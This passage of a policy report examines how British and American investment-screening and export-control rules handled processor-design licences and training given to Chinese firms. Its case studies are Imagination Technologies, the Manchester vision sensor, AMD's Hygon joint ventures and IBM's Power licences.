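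Ministers may also have lacked the power to do more. Under the Enterprise Act 2002, they could generally intervene in a merger on national security grounds only if the target's British turnover was more than £70 million, or if the merger gave the companies at least a quarter of some British market. Imagination earned most of its money from customers abroad. In June 2018, seven months after the sale, the government cut the turnover threshold to £1 million for some types of company, including those that design processors.

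The public record contains no binding promise from 2017 about what Canyon Bridge would do with the technology. In April 2020, the Foreign Affairs Committee's chairman, Tugendhat (2020), wrote to Black and first asked what assurances the buyers had given about Imagination's future ownership and control. The Canyon Bridge partners, Bingham, Kao and Kuo (2020), replied three days after dismissing Black. They wrote that cancelling the board changes had dealt with many of the committee's points, but did not mention any assurances from 2017.

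### The intervention of April 2020

The government's intervention that month was about directors. Oliver Dowden, then the minister for digital policy, had the emergency board meeting cancelled and demanded that Bingham provide more information about the alleged attempt to take control, according to Datenna. The MP David Davis had campaigned for him to act. ITPro's *GCHQ and NCSC alerted over Imagination Technologies Chinese takeover* reported that GCHQ and the National Cyber Security Centre were following developments. That is compatible with Black's complaint that GCHQ did nothing when he went to it, since an agency can follow a dispute without acting.

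Dowden had no obvious legal power to tell a private company whom to appoint to its board. His intervention worked because Canyon Bridge and China Reform chose to give way, and it created no lasting rule about what Imagination could sell.

The partners' letter to Tugendhat contained new commitments that Imagination would stay based in Britain, that its strategy would still be set there, and that most of its employees would remain there. About 550 of the company's roughly 850 employees were in Britain, so Canyon Bridge could have moved more than 120 British jobs abroad without breaking these commitments. The letter also reported that Imagination had filed 304 patents in 2019.

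All of these commitments are compatible with the licences. A company can keep its headquarters, engineers and patents in Britain while the engineers teach foreign customers how its designs work. Innosilicon announced its use of an Imagination GPU in October 2020, six months after the letter. Dowden and the committee worried that Chinese directors might move the company, and did not ask for any limit on training.

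Yassaie, the former chief executive, called Britain's rules "lax" in evidence to the Foreign Affairs Committee in May. He argued that governments should control what happens to a powerful technology after a takeover, as well as who buys it, and thought it reasonable for ministers to be able to revisit a deal for about six months. Black proposed scoring each deal on how likely foreign control was and how much it could harm the economy and national security. The following year, Parliament passed the NSI Act, which went much further than Yassaie had suggested.

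### How the NSI Act applies to a licence

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 covers assets as well as companies. The assets include land, equipment and "ideas, information or techniques" with economic value, such as source code, designs and trade secrets. Someone acquires control of an asset by gaining a right that lets them use it, or use it more than before. A licence to use a processor design therefore gives the licensee control under the Act, even though the licensor still owns the design and can license it to others. The Act excludes items already on the main export control lists, so export control officials handle licences for listed designs.

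A knowledge-transfer programme could count too, if the contract gives the customer a right to use the techniques its engineers learn. It is much less clear that the Act would cover an engineer who moves to a foreign company and takes only their experience with them.

A buyer must notify the government before it acquires more than 25% of a company in any of 17 sensitive sectors, and a purchase without approval is void. For a licence, notification is voluntary. The parties may want to notify to make sure ministers will not undo the deal later. If they expect ministers to object, they have a reason not to notify, because the government may not notice the deal.

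Ministers can "call in" a deal that nobody notified. For a licence, they must do so within five years of the deal and within six months of becoming aware of it. During the review, they can order the parties to stop work. Afterwards, they can impose conditions, block the deal or require the parties to unwind it.

The Act came into force on 4 January 2022 and covers deals made on or after 12 November 2020. Innosilicon had announced its card before the November date, so its original licence was probably out of reach. The dates of the other two licences are not public. If Imagination signed them after 12 November 2020, and ministers had known about them, they could have been called in at the start of 2022 and the training suspended, perhaps with a year or more still to go. The training was probably over by the time the Guardian and UK-China Transparency published their investigations in December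 2024. Ministers have six months to call in a deal once they become aware of it. Because the allegations were front-page news, that period would have ended by the summer of 2025 at the latest.

Ministers could have ordered the customers to return source code, but the customers might not have obeyed a British order, and their engineers would still have kept what they had learned. When a licence includes training, the power to review the deal up to five years later is therefore much less useful than the power to stop it beforehand.

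### The Manchester vision sensor

Ministers used that power in July 2022 to block a licence between the University of Manchester and Beijing Infinite Vision Technology. It was the first deal of any kind they blocked under the Act.

The licence concerned two vision sensors, SCAMP-5 and SCAMP-7. Manchester's engineers put a tiny processor in each pixel, so the sensor can start to analyse the scene before any image leaves the chip. An ordinary digital camera sends its images to a separate processor. SCAMP-5 has a grid of 256 by 256 pixels, which gives it 65,536 processors. It can send out just the result, such as the position of a moving object, which saves time and power. This would help a small robot avoid obstacles and a drone or missile follow a target.

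The proposed licence would have allowed the Chinese company to use the university's intellectual property to develop, test, verify, manufacture and sell products. No company would have changed owners, and the university would have kept its patents and staff. Kwasi Kwarteng, then business secretary, decided that the technology had civilian and military uses and could help to build defence or technological capabilities that might endanger national security. His order of 20 July prohibited the transfer.

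Kwarteng could act on what the technology might make possible. He did not have to show that Beijing Infinite Vision worked for the Chinese army, as he probably would have under the military end-use control. On the same reasoning, ministers could have blocked a licence that gave a Chinese customer the source code of a programmable GPU and two years of lessons in how to change it. Imagination might have replied that its GPUs were ordinary commercial products with many competitors, whereas few groups could make a sensor like Manchester's. Ministers would have had to decide how much that difference mattered, and the Manchester order does not settle it.

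The order did not stop Chinese engineers from reading the papers that Manchester's researchers had published on SCAMP over the years, but it did prevent the transfer of what was unpublished, including designs and practical help. The timing of an intervention matters greatly. Ministers stopped the Manchester deal before the customer had learned anything from it, whereas any review of Imagination's licences in 2022 would have begun after much teaching had already taken place.

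The public knows about the Manchester case because Britain publishes its final orders. Aline Doussin, the trade lawyer, told MPs in May 2026 that most decisions in other countries never become public. She said Britain had received more than 1,000 notifications in the previous year. As she recalled, it attached conditions to only about 4% or 5% of clearances, compared with almost half in France. Conditions could suit a design licence well. Ministers could, for example, let a customer use a finished GPU but forbid the licensor to hand over its verification methods.

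### Two gaps that MPs heard about in 2026

At the same hearing Doussin explained that Britain has no equivalent of the American rule on deemed exports. Under that rule, a company may need permission to show controlled technology to a foreign national, even within the United States. British officials would usually have no authority over a meeting of this kind in Britain. American controls also follow an item after it leaves the country, so American officials know more about where sensitive technology ends up.

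A British deemed-export rule would have had a limited effect on Imagination's licences. The American rule applies only to controlled technology, so if Imagination's designs were below the control thresholds, its engineers could have taught them to foreign visitors under either country's approach. Much of the teaching probably took place by video, because the programme coincided with the pandemic's travel restrictions, and a video lesson given to someone abroad is already an export. The lack of a British rule matters more for a company whose designs are controlled and whose foreign customers send engineers to Britain for months.

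The other gap concerns deals that look harmless when officials review them one at a time. Black told the committee that a customer could take a lawful licence from one company and lawful design help from another, and end up with a military capability that no official would have approved in a single deal. He proposed much the same remedy as in 2020, which was to judge what the parties intend.

Black is right about the problem, but intentions would be hard to judge. Only the customer knows the whole plan, so the licensor may know nothing about the other supplier and may sincerely tell officials that the design is for consumer products. Even a rule requiring applicants to submit related agreements together would help only with the agreements they knew about. Officials would have a better chance of noticing the connection if they tracked each customer across several suppliers and across both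 export licensing and investment screening.

Pat McFadden, then the minister in charge of decisions under the NSI Act, said in evidence for the Business and Trade Sub-Committee's *UK Economic Security* (2025) that his team handled about 70 or 80 cases a month and looked for patterns across them. He said that staying in the job let a minister see "the movie rather than just the snapshots". He had held the post for only a year and believed that only one person had held it longer, so his predecessors had seen few patterns. The team also cannot find patterns in deals that nobody notifies, and companies do not have to notify licences.

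In 2026, Sam Goodman of the China Strategic Risks Institute raised the related problem that many older investments are now beyond the five-year limit. Canyon Bridge's purchase of Imagination is one of them, because it took place before the earliest date the Act covers. Goodman preferred New Zealand's law, which has no such limit, but accepted that undoing old deals would be legally very difficult. If Canyon Bridge finds a buyer for Imagination, the sale would almost certainly require ministers' approval, which would let them set conditions on future licences, though not on past ones.

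### The government's reply

The trade minister, Sir Chris Bryant, told the Business and Trade Committee on 30 June 2026 that the investment screening process was "very robust" and that businesses largely understood it. The MPs did not ask him or his officials about deemed exports or about separate deals that have a combined effect, so the government has not answered either criticism directly.

Kate Joseph, a senior official in Bryant's department, defended deciding each case separately on the grounds that the risks and economic benefits differ so much between deals. She said officials from several departments pool their analysis, including intelligence, and would never let a deal through for lack of time or staff. This is a good answer to the charge that officials look at each deal too narrowly, but it does not apply to design licences that officials never see.

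Bryant's main complaint was that the government takes too long to decide. He also doubted that ministers could give companies a traffic-light guide to acceptable Chinese business, because the risks change and the government would want to keep some of its concerns private. Companies that license designs must therefore judge for themselves whether to notify the government, with little guidance on what ministers would object to.

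Recent reforms have dealt with other matters. In July 2025 the government consulted on giving semiconductors their own category among the sectors with compulsory notification, but that duty applies to purchases of companies, not to licences. On 25 June 2026 officials announced a simpler export licence for dual-use goods going to friendly countries, and extended it to South Korea, Singapore and several other places. They expect it to save companies more than 500 applications a year, according to Squire Patton Boggs' *The UK's New Consolidated Dual-Use Open General Export Licence*. The change could free officials to spend more time on difficult cases, but it left the control lists the same. A company that licenses an unlisted GPU design to a Chinese customer, and trains the customer's engineers, still does not have to tell the government unless it knows of a weapons use or officials have already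 written to it.

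## AMD's joint ventures with Hygon

The United States faced a similar problem with design licences several years before Britain did. In February 2016 the American chip company AMD agreed to license a processor design to two joint ventures in China and to help their engineers turn it into products. The support ended in June 2019, when the US Commerce Department put both ventures on the Entity List. AMD's Chinese partner, now called Hygon, has kept releasing new processors since then, so its record shows what a customer can do after the licensor stops helping.

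AMD licensed the design of a server processor that runs x86, the instruction set used by most personal computers and servers. Intel created x86 and AMD extended it. AMD also used the licensed processor core, Zen, in its own Ryzen desktop and EPYC server chips.

### Who owned and did what

AMD's partner was Tianjin Haiguang Advanced Technology Investment (THATIC), which AnandTech's *China Calling* described as an investment arm of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. THATIC later took the name Hygon Information Technology. It and AMD shared two companies in Chengdu, with the stakes that WikiChip gives:

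| Company | Owners | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Haiguang Microelectronics (HMC) | AMD 51%, THATIC 49% | Held the licensed design and ordered the chips |
| Haiguang Integrated Circuit Design (the design venture) | AMD 30%, THATIC 70% | Asked for changes, then packaged and sold the chips |

Cutress and Wilson (2020), in *Testing a Chinese x86 CPU*, described how the two companies worked together:

1. AMD licensed one core design to HMC, with a suggested layout for the rest of the chip.
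2. HMC sent the design venture a floorplan, which shows where each part of the chip goes, but not the source design.
3. The design venture requested changes, and AMD's engineers at HMC accepted or rejected them.
4. HMC had the foundry GlobalFoundries make the chips, and sold them to the design venture.
5. The design venture packaged the chips and sold them in China.

Under this arrangement, the Chinese partner could specify the changes it wanted without learning how to make them. But THATIC owned nearly half of HMC, which held the design, and the public record does not show how many of HMC's engineers came from the Chinese side or what design material they could read.

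Cutress and Wilson also wrote that AMD owned at least 51% of THATIC. They probably confused it with HMC, since AMD described THATIC as a "third-party Chinese entity" in its 2016 annual report (*10-K*). By 2022 THATIC's largest shareholder was Sugon, a Chinese supercomputer maker, with 32.10%. AMD was not among the ten shareholders that Miao and Zhang (2022) listed in a stockbroker's report, *国产 CPU 领军，受益于行业信创加速，成长空间广阔*.

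### Why there were two companies

AMD could not simply license x86 to a Chinese company because it shares x86 patents with Intel under an agreement that forbids sub-licensing. Design & Reuse's *AMD Licenses x86 To China* predicted that Intel might object to the deal on those grounds. WikiChip explains that AMD avoided this restriction by owning most of HMC, so the x86 rights formally stayed with a company that AMD controlled.

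This would also explain why the design venture had to buy its own chips from HMC. Once a company with the patent rights has sold a chip, the buyer generally needs no licence to package and resell it. A 70% Chinese-owned company could therefore sell x86 processors without holding any x86 rights.

AMD's majority stake in HMC did not exempt its transfers from export controls, because sending technology to China is an export even if the recipient is the sender's own subsidiary. AMD needed the Commerce Department to agree that the design was not restricted, and AMD says the department agreed before any transfer.

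The structure mattered more for investment screening. In 2016 CFIUS could review deals that gave a foreign buyer control of an American business. THATIC invested in new Chinese companies, to which AMD contributed patents and a licence, but it bought no part of AMD. According to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Fires Back at China Chip Accusations in Strongly Worded Statement*, the Wall Street Journal reported that Pentagon officials tried to get AMD to submit the deal to CFIUS. AMD reportedly refused because it believed CFIUS had no jurisdiction over joint ventures. AMD's view was too broad as a general rule, since a joint venture can include an existing American business, but it was a reasonable reading of the law for this deal.

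### What AMD was paid

THATIC's side was to finance the ventures, and AMD did not have to put in any money. AMD told its investors that the licence fees would total about $293 million, payable over several years as the project reached milestones. It also expected a royalty on sales, and promised "certain engineering and technical support" for developing the products.

The money mattered to AMD, which was in poor financial health. In 2016 it received $97 million from the licence, and its operations as a whole generated $90 million in cash. Without the deal, they would have used up $7 million. The full fee was dozens of times the several million dollars that Imagination reportedly charged for each of its Chinese licences.

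Estimates differ on how much AMD had earned by the time the United States intervened. Cutress and Wilson put it at around $200 million. Tom's Hardware, citing an investment writer, gives licensing income of $88 million in 2016, $52 million in 2017, $86 million in 2018 and $60 million in the first three months of 2019, a total of $286 million. The higher total is more likely, because the 2016 figure matches AMD's annual report and AMD reported $52 million for the first nine months of 2017.

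If the higher total is right, AMD had earned nearly 98% of the fee three months before the Entity List additions. Since the fee depended on milestones, AMD had probably delivered almost everything it had agreed to. The listing could cut off later help, but it came too late to prevent the original transfer.

AMD also told investors that it would not include either venture in its consolidated accounts, because it lacked "unilateral power" over their sales, manufacturing and product development. Accountants and patent lawyers use different tests of control, so this does not contradict AMD's position on x86. But it is a reason to doubt that AMD's 51% stake in HMC let it decide alone what the ventures would develop.

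### How close the first processor was to Zen

The first Hygon processors, called Dhyana, went on sale in China in 2018. AnandTech's *Spotted at Computex* reported that they used the same packaging and socket as AMD's EPYC chips.

Cutress and Wilson later tested an 8-core system and a server with two 32-core processors. The machines had apparently belonged to an American subsidiary of Hygon or Sugon that closed after the listing. They found that each core had the same basic layout as AMD's Zen core and the same cache sizes, with 64 kilobytes for instructions, 32 for data and 512 for both. Performance on whole-number arithmetic was also about the same.

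The best-documented change was to encryption. AMD's server chips can protect data-centre customers from one another by encrypting the memory of each virtual machine (a simulated computer that shares hardware with others). According to AnandTech's *Chinese Zen-Based CPU on Sale*, Hao Feng of Hygon said that Dhyana's version works similarly but replaces the usual algorithms, such as RSA and AES, with the Chinese national standards SM2, SM3 and SM4.

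Replacing these functions takes skill, but much less than designing a processor core. An encryption unit has a precise published specification, and engineers can test it without understanding how the core decides which instruction to run next. The change shows that Hygon could adapt a chip to Chinese requirements, with AMD's approval, but gives little evidence about whether Hygon could have designed Zen.

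The other differences mostly made Dhyana slower. Cutress and Wilson found that it could do only one of certain kinds of addition per clock cycle, where AMD's EPYC could do two, and only two of some logical operations, where EPYC could do four. Division and square roots on fractional numbers were also slower. They suspected that AMD had weakened the design to satisfy American export rules, but AMD refused to tell them what was different. Their suspicion is plausible because those rules measure a processor by its speed on fractional numbers, and whole-number performance hardly changed.

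Some of the oddities may have had ordinary causes. The 8-core machine seemed to be an early engineering sample, and the testers attributed the failure of one group of instructions to a firmware bug. The server chip took about ten times as long as a desktop Zen to produce a random seed, but some of AMD's own laptop chips have the same delay, so it may not be a sign of tampering with the chip's security.

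### Briefings and reviews

In June 2019 the Wall Street Journal reported that AMD had given China the "keys to the kingdom", a phrase from Robert Spalding, a retired brigadier general who had worked on the National Security Council. PC Gamer's *AMD refutes report it improperly sold x86 CPU technology to China* quotes him as adding that "everything today is built on x86".

Spalding's remark conflates the instruction set with the circuits. China already had some access to x86, because the Shanghai company Zhaoxin made x86 processors through a venture with Taiwan's VIA. AMD added a fast, modern core and engineers who knew how to make it work, which was valuable but limited to one generation of one product.

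Current and former national security officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that AMD had structured the ventures to sidestep American rules, according to CRN's *AMD Disputes WSJ Story Claiming Chinese Joint Ventures Sidestepped U.S. Regulations*. Engadget's *AMD denies improperly sharing CPU tech with China* (2019) adds that the Commerce and Defense Departments had reportedly raised concerns.

AMD's general counsel, Harry Wolin, replied that the company had briefed both departments and other agencies from 2015, before it entered the ventures, and had received "no objections whatsoever". He said the technology was slower than other processors already on the market. Fortune (2019) reported AMD's position that the ventures did not involve its high-performance chips. But Dhyana had the same basic core as AMD's best server processor of the time, and AMD's position is hard to reconcile with the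 test results unless the company meant that it had first slowed the design down.

The Journal also reported that Commerce officials told AMD in a June 2017 letter that they suspected the deal violated export controls, and that AMD replied that it was complying. If the report is right, AMD's claim about objections holds at most for the period before the ventures were set up. The letter evidently did not end the project, since AMD earned more than half of its fee after 2016.

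AMD and its critics could both be largely right, because a briefing is a much weaker check than a review. An agency that hears a briefing may have no power to stop the deal and no duty to reach a decision. In a review, CFIUS could have imposed conditions, such as a limit on which engineers saw the source design. Commerce could decide whether a particular technology needed an export licence, but no agency was responsible for judging the design licence, the engineering support and the Chinese partner's shareholders together. TechNode's *AMD claims no wrongdoing in passing US chip tech to China* (2019) reasonably called this a legal grey area. To address it, members of Congress proposed a bill that would have let CFIUS review design licences that came with support.

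Wolin also said that AMD had put "significant protections" in place to stop anyone from misusing its designs or reverse engineering them to develop future generations of processors. He did not describe the protections, but one may have been giving the design venture floorplans instead of source code. AMD also limited the ventures to the original core. Its chief executive, Lisa Su, confirmed shortly before the listing that AMD was not licensing anything newer to them, so they would not get Zen 2, the core's successor.

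### The Entity List additions of June 2019

On 24 June 2019 the Commerce Department added Sugon, THATIC, the two ventures and the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology to the Entity List. The Wuxi institute belonged to a research institute of the Chinese army's General Staff.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) gives the department's reasons, which mostly concerned supercomputers. Sugon and the Wuxi institute were two of the three organisations leading China's effort to build exascale machines, which do a billion billion calculations per second. Sugon had publicly acknowledged that its computers had military uses and users. The department listed THATIC because it considered Sugon the majority owner, and the two ventures because THATIC owned large stakes in them.

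The department could act because the companies' ownership created a "significant risk". It did not accuse the ventures of military work or AMD of breaking the law. It later listed Biren and Moore Threads on different grounds, for developing advanced chips. An ownership test is easier to apply, but ownership can change. Sugon's 32.10% stake in 2022 was well short of a majority, though new investors may have reduced its share since 2019.

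The listing required a licence for everything covered by American export rules, and officials would presume against granting one. The law firm Baker McKenzie explained that the requirement bound suppliers anywhere in the world. It also covered transfers inside China, so HMC might have needed American permission to pass AMD's technology to the design venture next door. American officials would have found such a transfer very hard to detect.

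AMD said it had restricted sales and taken steps to ensure it transferred no more technology to the listed companies. Cutress and Wilson noted that the ventures kept the design they had already licensed, but that HMC could no longer freely order chips from GlobalFoundries. They concluded that the listing had in effect made the project "dead".

### What Hygon did without AMD

Hygon made its first annual profit in 2021 and listed its shares in Shanghai in August 2022. In a notice published in China Securities Journal, it told investors that AMD had stopped providing technical services after the US government added Hygon to its Entity List, and that it had developed its later products itself. By the end of 2021 it was selling two generations of server processor, Hygon 1 and Hygon 2, and an accelerator for AI and scientific computing called Shensuan 1.

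Hygon 2 is weak evidence of independence. A server processor commonly takes three years or more to develop, so Hygon's engineers may have done much of the design while AMD was still helping. Hygon 3 is better evidence because it was out by the end of 2023, four and a half years after the support stopped, according to the broker's report *国产 CPU+DCU龙头，AI算力国产化势不可逆* (2024). The report says Hygon has absorbed AMD's technology and can develop new generations by itself, though a broker recommending a company's shares has a reason to judge it favourably.

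The strongest sign of independent work came in June 2026, when Mujtaba (2026) reported in *Hygon's 128-Core & 512-Thread C86 CPU Targets Intel Xeon* that Hygon had presented a processor with up to 128 cores and 512 threads, or four per core. A thread is a separate stream of instructions, and a core that handles several can work on one while another waits for data. The original Zen core handles two. To go from two to four, engineers must change how the core stores, schedules and divides its work, and verify that the threads never corrupt one another's results. AMD's server processors still run at most two threads per core, so Hygon cannot have taken this feature from them.

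Hygon may still be well behind AMD. The new processor does 15% more work per clock tick than Hygon's earlier chips, but AMD has released several generations of Zen since the one it licensed. Running four threads per core instead of two also does not double a processor's speed, because the threads share the same arithmetic circuits. Cutress and Wilson's method would show how much of Zen is left. If the new core's caches and internal tables still have the old sizes and delays, Hygon probably extended AMD's design rather than replacing it.

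The origin of Hygon's accelerators is less clear. When the ventures began, AMD spoke of licensing x86 and system-on-chip designs, which do not obviously include an AI accelerator. Miao and Zhang nevertheless described both product lines as based on early AMD technology. According to the 2024 broker's report, a second generation of accelerators was on sale and a third was in development. The broker expected the first generation to reach at least 40% of the performance of Nvidia's A100, an AI chip from 2020. ServerNews' *Китайские x86-процессоры Hygon C86-5G получили 128 ядер с поддержкой 512 потоков* (2026) reported that Hygon was developing more accelerators.

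Hygon's revenue rose from 2.3 billion yuan in 2021 to 14.4 billion in 2025, with a net profit of 2.5 billion, according to its preliminary results. *Hygon's revenue jumps 58% on AI chip demand, but growth slows* (Li, 2026) reports that revenue grew by another 57.58% in the first nine months of 2026, although growth was slowing. Chinese buyers have strong political reasons to choose a domestic supplier, so the sales are poor evidence of the chips' quality. The sales do show that Hygon found foundries to make the chips, despite losing free access to GlobalFoundries.

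The income also pays for the engineers who replaced AMD's. Hygon spent 4.57 billion yuan (about $640 million) on research and development in 2025, according to Quartr's *Hygon Information Technology (688041) Q4 2025 earnings summary* (2026). That is more than twice AMD's entire licence fee. AMD's help gave Hygon a product it could sell early, but the later generations cost far more to develop than the licence did to buy.

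Hygon had advantages that a customer cut off earlier would lack. AMD supported it for more than three years, and Hygon had a finished processor on the market before the support stopped, so its engineers could compare each new design with one that worked. Its chips could also run the huge amount of software already written for x86, whereas Moore Threads and Biren had to persuade developers to support new chips.

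Hygon's progress also casts doubt on AMD's protections. Engineers can't develop several new generations of processors from a floorplan, so Hygon must have either obtained the source design, probably through HMC, or learned to write its own. Neither would necessarily have broken the contract, which may have allowed Hygon to build successors. Hygon told investors in 2022 that it had always complied with the licence and that nothing had yet restricted its use of AMD's technology.

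Hygon warned investors that it might lose the right to use the licensed technology. Designing new circuits would not remove this risk, because any x86 processor may need x86 patents. If Hygon's rights still depend on AMD's majority stake in HMC, AMD could cause Hygon serious trouble by selling that stake. The American government's power over the licence itself is less clear. Discussing a separate AMD chip-packaging venture, the Jamestown Foundation's *The Chip Packaging IP That Export Controls Cannot Reach* points out that American rules do not settle whether CFIUS can review licences granted before the law changed in 2018.

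## IBM's Power licence and the American bill to review licences with support

IBM began licensing server processors to Chinese companies two years before AMD did, and without AMD's elaborate joint ventures. In 2018 it was a leading opponent of a bill to let CFIUS review licences that came with technical help. Congress dropped that part of the bill and relied on export controls instead.

### What IBM licensed

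Power is the family of processors that IBM designs for its own servers. In 2013 IBM formed the OpenPower Consortium with Google, Nvidia and two other companies to get more firms using Power. IT Jungle's *Court Throws Out Lawsuit From Chinese Power Systems Partner Against Big Blue* (2022) explains that IBM let others license and modify both the instruction set and the designs of the Power8 and Power9 processors.

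Suzhou PowerCore was one of the first Chinese customers. Brad McCredie, the IBM vice-president in charge of the effort, told IT Jungle (2014) that PowerCore would assemble a chip development team and adapt Power8 for Chinese servers and storage. It would start with modest changes, and IBM would make the chips at its foundry in East Fishkill, New York. IT Jungle suspected that this was mostly "a teaching exercise" that might lead to a longer partnership.

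That was a reasonable guess. A company still assembling its chip team cannot alter a server processor from files alone, so IBM's engineers must have answered many questions. How much formal training they gave is much less clear than in Imagination's case, where former employees described the lessons.

PowerCore announced its version, the CP1, in March 2015. It was the first chip from OpenPower, and another Chinese company, Zoom Netcom, planned to use it in its RedPower servers, according to *IBM Technology Adopted in Chinese Chips, Servers* (2015). McCredie had described the plan only 14 months earlier. A new team could hardly have redesigned a server processor in that time, so the CP1 was probably very close to IBM's Power8. In 2022 IT Jungle still described PowerCore as the company that had made a Power8 chip, which was two generations old by then. Hygon's later processors are much better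 evidence than the CP1 that a customer learned to design for itself.

IBM's deal with the Beijing company Teamsun was broader. IBM agreed to provide a partial blueprint of its higher-end servers and the software that ran on them, and obtained permission under American export law, according to Mozur (2015) in *IBM Venture With China Stirs Concerns*. The Chinese government said in a statement that the aim was to "digest and integrate" IBM's core technologies, including chips, servers and storage, according to Electronic Design's *IBM engages with China on server initiative* (2015). Fox Business' *Did International Business Machines Corp. Make the Right Move in China?* reported that IBM also signed licences with the server maker Inspur and the software firm Youyou.

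### The security objections and IBM's answers

The Teamsun project drew attention because Shen Changxiang, a 74-year-old former military engineer, was overseeing it for the Chinese government. He had supervised the cybersecurity of China's strategic missiles, led computer security research for its navy, and warned against relying on American technology. In December 2014 he became the project's chief scientist, to help Teamsun absorb the technology IBM had licensed and build on it.

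Shen's appointment shows that the Chinese government cared about acquiring the know-how, but it doesn't show that the government wanted IBM's servers for weapons. A country worried about American spying has good reason to want computers it can build itself. According to Mozur, IBM declined to discuss Shen, saying he was not an employee. That was true, but the critics were worried about whom IBM's partner was working with.

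The wider complaint was about the growing number of such partnerships. According to a press report on News Sniffer, American security experts accepted that the shared technologies were commercial, but pointed out that armed forces increasingly depended on commercial technology. IT Jungle later suggested, without offering evidence, that IBM had made its designs modifiable partly so that Chinese companies could add "trapdoor" security functions to please their government. A more ordinary reason to alter a processor is to support Chinese encryption standards, and IBM was already discussing local encryption for its mainframes with customers.

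IBM gave its fullest reply in 2018, when Senator Tom Cotton sent written questions to Christopher Padilla, its vice-president for government affairs. The answers appear in the Senate Banking Committee's *CFIUS Reform* (2019), the record of a January 2018 hearing. Padilla wrote that IBM checked its Chinese partners against government lists and required them by contract to obey American export rules, including those on military use. He denied that Chinese organisations had ever pressed IBM to hand over technology. He added that most of IBM's business in China needed no individual export licence.

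Cotton had also asked how IBM's transfers affected America's technological lead. Padilla answered that export controls had long kept China "several generations behind" the technology sold elsewhere. That answer is hard to reconcile with the PowerCore licence. IBM had not yet begun selling Power8 servers when IT Jungle reported the plan in January 2014. PowerCore was therefore preparing to modify IBM's newest processor, unless IBM removed something important from PowerCore's copy.

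### The wording of the 2017 bill

Senators John Cornyn and Dianne Feinstein introduced the Foreign Investment Risk Review Modernization Act, known as FIRRMA, in November 2017. At the time CFIUS could not review a licence, because a licence gives nobody control of an American business. The Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2017) contains the bill's original text. One clause would have let CFIUS review certain deals in which an American company supplied technology to a foreign person. It had four important parts:

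- The supplier had to be a "critical technology company", one that designed, made, tested, serviced or traded in at least one critical technology. These included many items already under export control, as well as emerging technologies that could help preserve an American military advantage.
- It had to contribute "both intellectual property and associated support". A patent licence with no help would not count, nor would advice with no intellectual property.
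- It could do so through "any type of arrangement". The bill gave a joint venture as an example, but nobody had to buy shares in anything.
- The clause exempted an "ordinary customer relationship".

The bill left CFIUS to define "intellectual property" and "associated support" in regulations, and did not define "ordinary customer relationship". The first condition was also broad because it applied to the company rather than the item being licensed. Unless the regulations excluded such cases, the clause could have covered a firm that made one critical chip even when it licensed a harmless one.

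Suppose an American company of this kind licenses the source design of a GPU to a Chinese start-up, allows it to alter the design, and has its own architects teach the start-up's engineers for two years. The source design is intellectual property, and the teaching is support by any sensible definition. The licensor's best argument would be that the start-up is an ordinary customer, much as Imagination defends its own licences as normal.

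CFIUS could have distinguished help with using a product from help with changing it. Advice on connecting a finished GPU to a memory controller would then be ordinary support, but lessons on verifying a redesigned cache would not. The PowerCore deal would probably have been reviewable under this test, because IBM said the deal was meant for the customer to build a team that could modify the processor.

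The parties could not easily have avoided review by putting the training in a separate contract. Another clause covered deals designed to evade the law, and anyone notifying CFIUS had to disclose side agreements, including those on transferring intellectual property. So reviewers would have seen every step that Ron Black, Imagination's former chief executive, described to MPs except the hiring. But they would have had trouble if one company sold the licence and an unrelated company sold the training, because neither would have supplied both.

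The bill also let CFIUS require the parties to some deals to declare them at least 45 days before completion. In choosing which deals, CFIUS could consider how hard it would be to repair the harm afterwards, which makes a licence with training an obvious candidate.

### The case for reviewing know-how

Cornyn argued that CFIUS should be able to review any deal with the same security consequences as a takeover. He told the Banking Committee that his bill left transfers of only intellectual property to export controls. It extended CFIUS review only to deals that also passed on know-how, which he called the "secret sauce", because these could help China acquire a whole industrial capability. Export controls would remain the first line of defence, with CFIUS as the second.

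Reviewing a licence together with its support suits chip design, where a customer may learn from many files and lessons that are not individually on a control list. Reviewers who looked at the whole deal would have a better chance of noticing what the customer could learn from them combined.

James Mulvenon, who had spent 20 years studying Chinese technology for American government agencies, gave the senators a more specific example. A company removes the 30% of a product's technology that is under export control and sends the rest to a joint venture in China. The company's engineers there still know the missing 30% and, because they want the venture to succeed, may help their Chinese colleagues recreate it.

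Mulvenon had said that the export control system did not cover this. Senator Chris Van Hollen pointed out that an engineer already needs a licence to tell a foreigner controlled information. Mulvenon conceded that the law applied, but said that enforcement depended on the goodwill of the people in the venture.

CFIUS would have had much the same difficulty once the engineers were at work. Senator Elizabeth Warren cited a draft Pentagon report that advised CFIUS to rely less on conditions attached to deals, because such conditions were hard to enforce. But the bill would have let CFIUS stop a deal before any engineers met.

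Government export officials did not think CFIUS reviews and export controls would interfere with each other. According to the National Law Review, officials including Richard Ashooh, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, supported giving CFIUS power over joint ventures abroad. Ashooh described CFIUS as one part of a larger structure that included his own bureau.

### The objections

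In *Statement of Christopher Padilla* (2018), Padilla supported most of the bill, including new powers over minority investments and land near military bases. He objected to the clause on intellectual property and support because CFIUS was created to review investment coming into the country, and the clause would have it review business going out. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2018) likewise wrote that the bill would make CFIUS a new export licensing agency.

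Padilla predicted that the number of CFIUS cases would rise from about 250 a year to many thousands, perhaps tens of thousands. He said that CFIUS might have to review the sale of a server with technical support to a bank in Singapore, or even the licensing of a trademark. The trademark example is weak, because a trademark licence without support would not have met the clause's test. The server example is better, because the bill gave IBM no assurance that CFIUS would consider the bank an ordinary customer, as most people would.

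Nobody could reliably estimate the workload until CFIUS had defined the terms. Gary Hufbauer, an economist at the Peterson Institute, expected at least 1,000 cases and thought CFIUS would need about $100 million a year. Padilla guessed that CFIUS had fewer than 100 staff across all the agencies. Cornyn answered that the expansion would take effect only when CFIUS had enough people, and that a few years of reviews would cost less than one B-21 bomber.

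IBM's other main objection was that the United States would be acting alone. Padilla cited an estimate that three-quarters of the world's research spending in 2017 was outside the United States, so a Chinese customer refused an American design could often buy a foreign one. Imagination's licences support his argument, because if CFIUS had stopped an American company from licensing a GPU, a British company could still have done so. He also warned that companies would move research abroad, and noted that IBM had 12 laboratories around the world.

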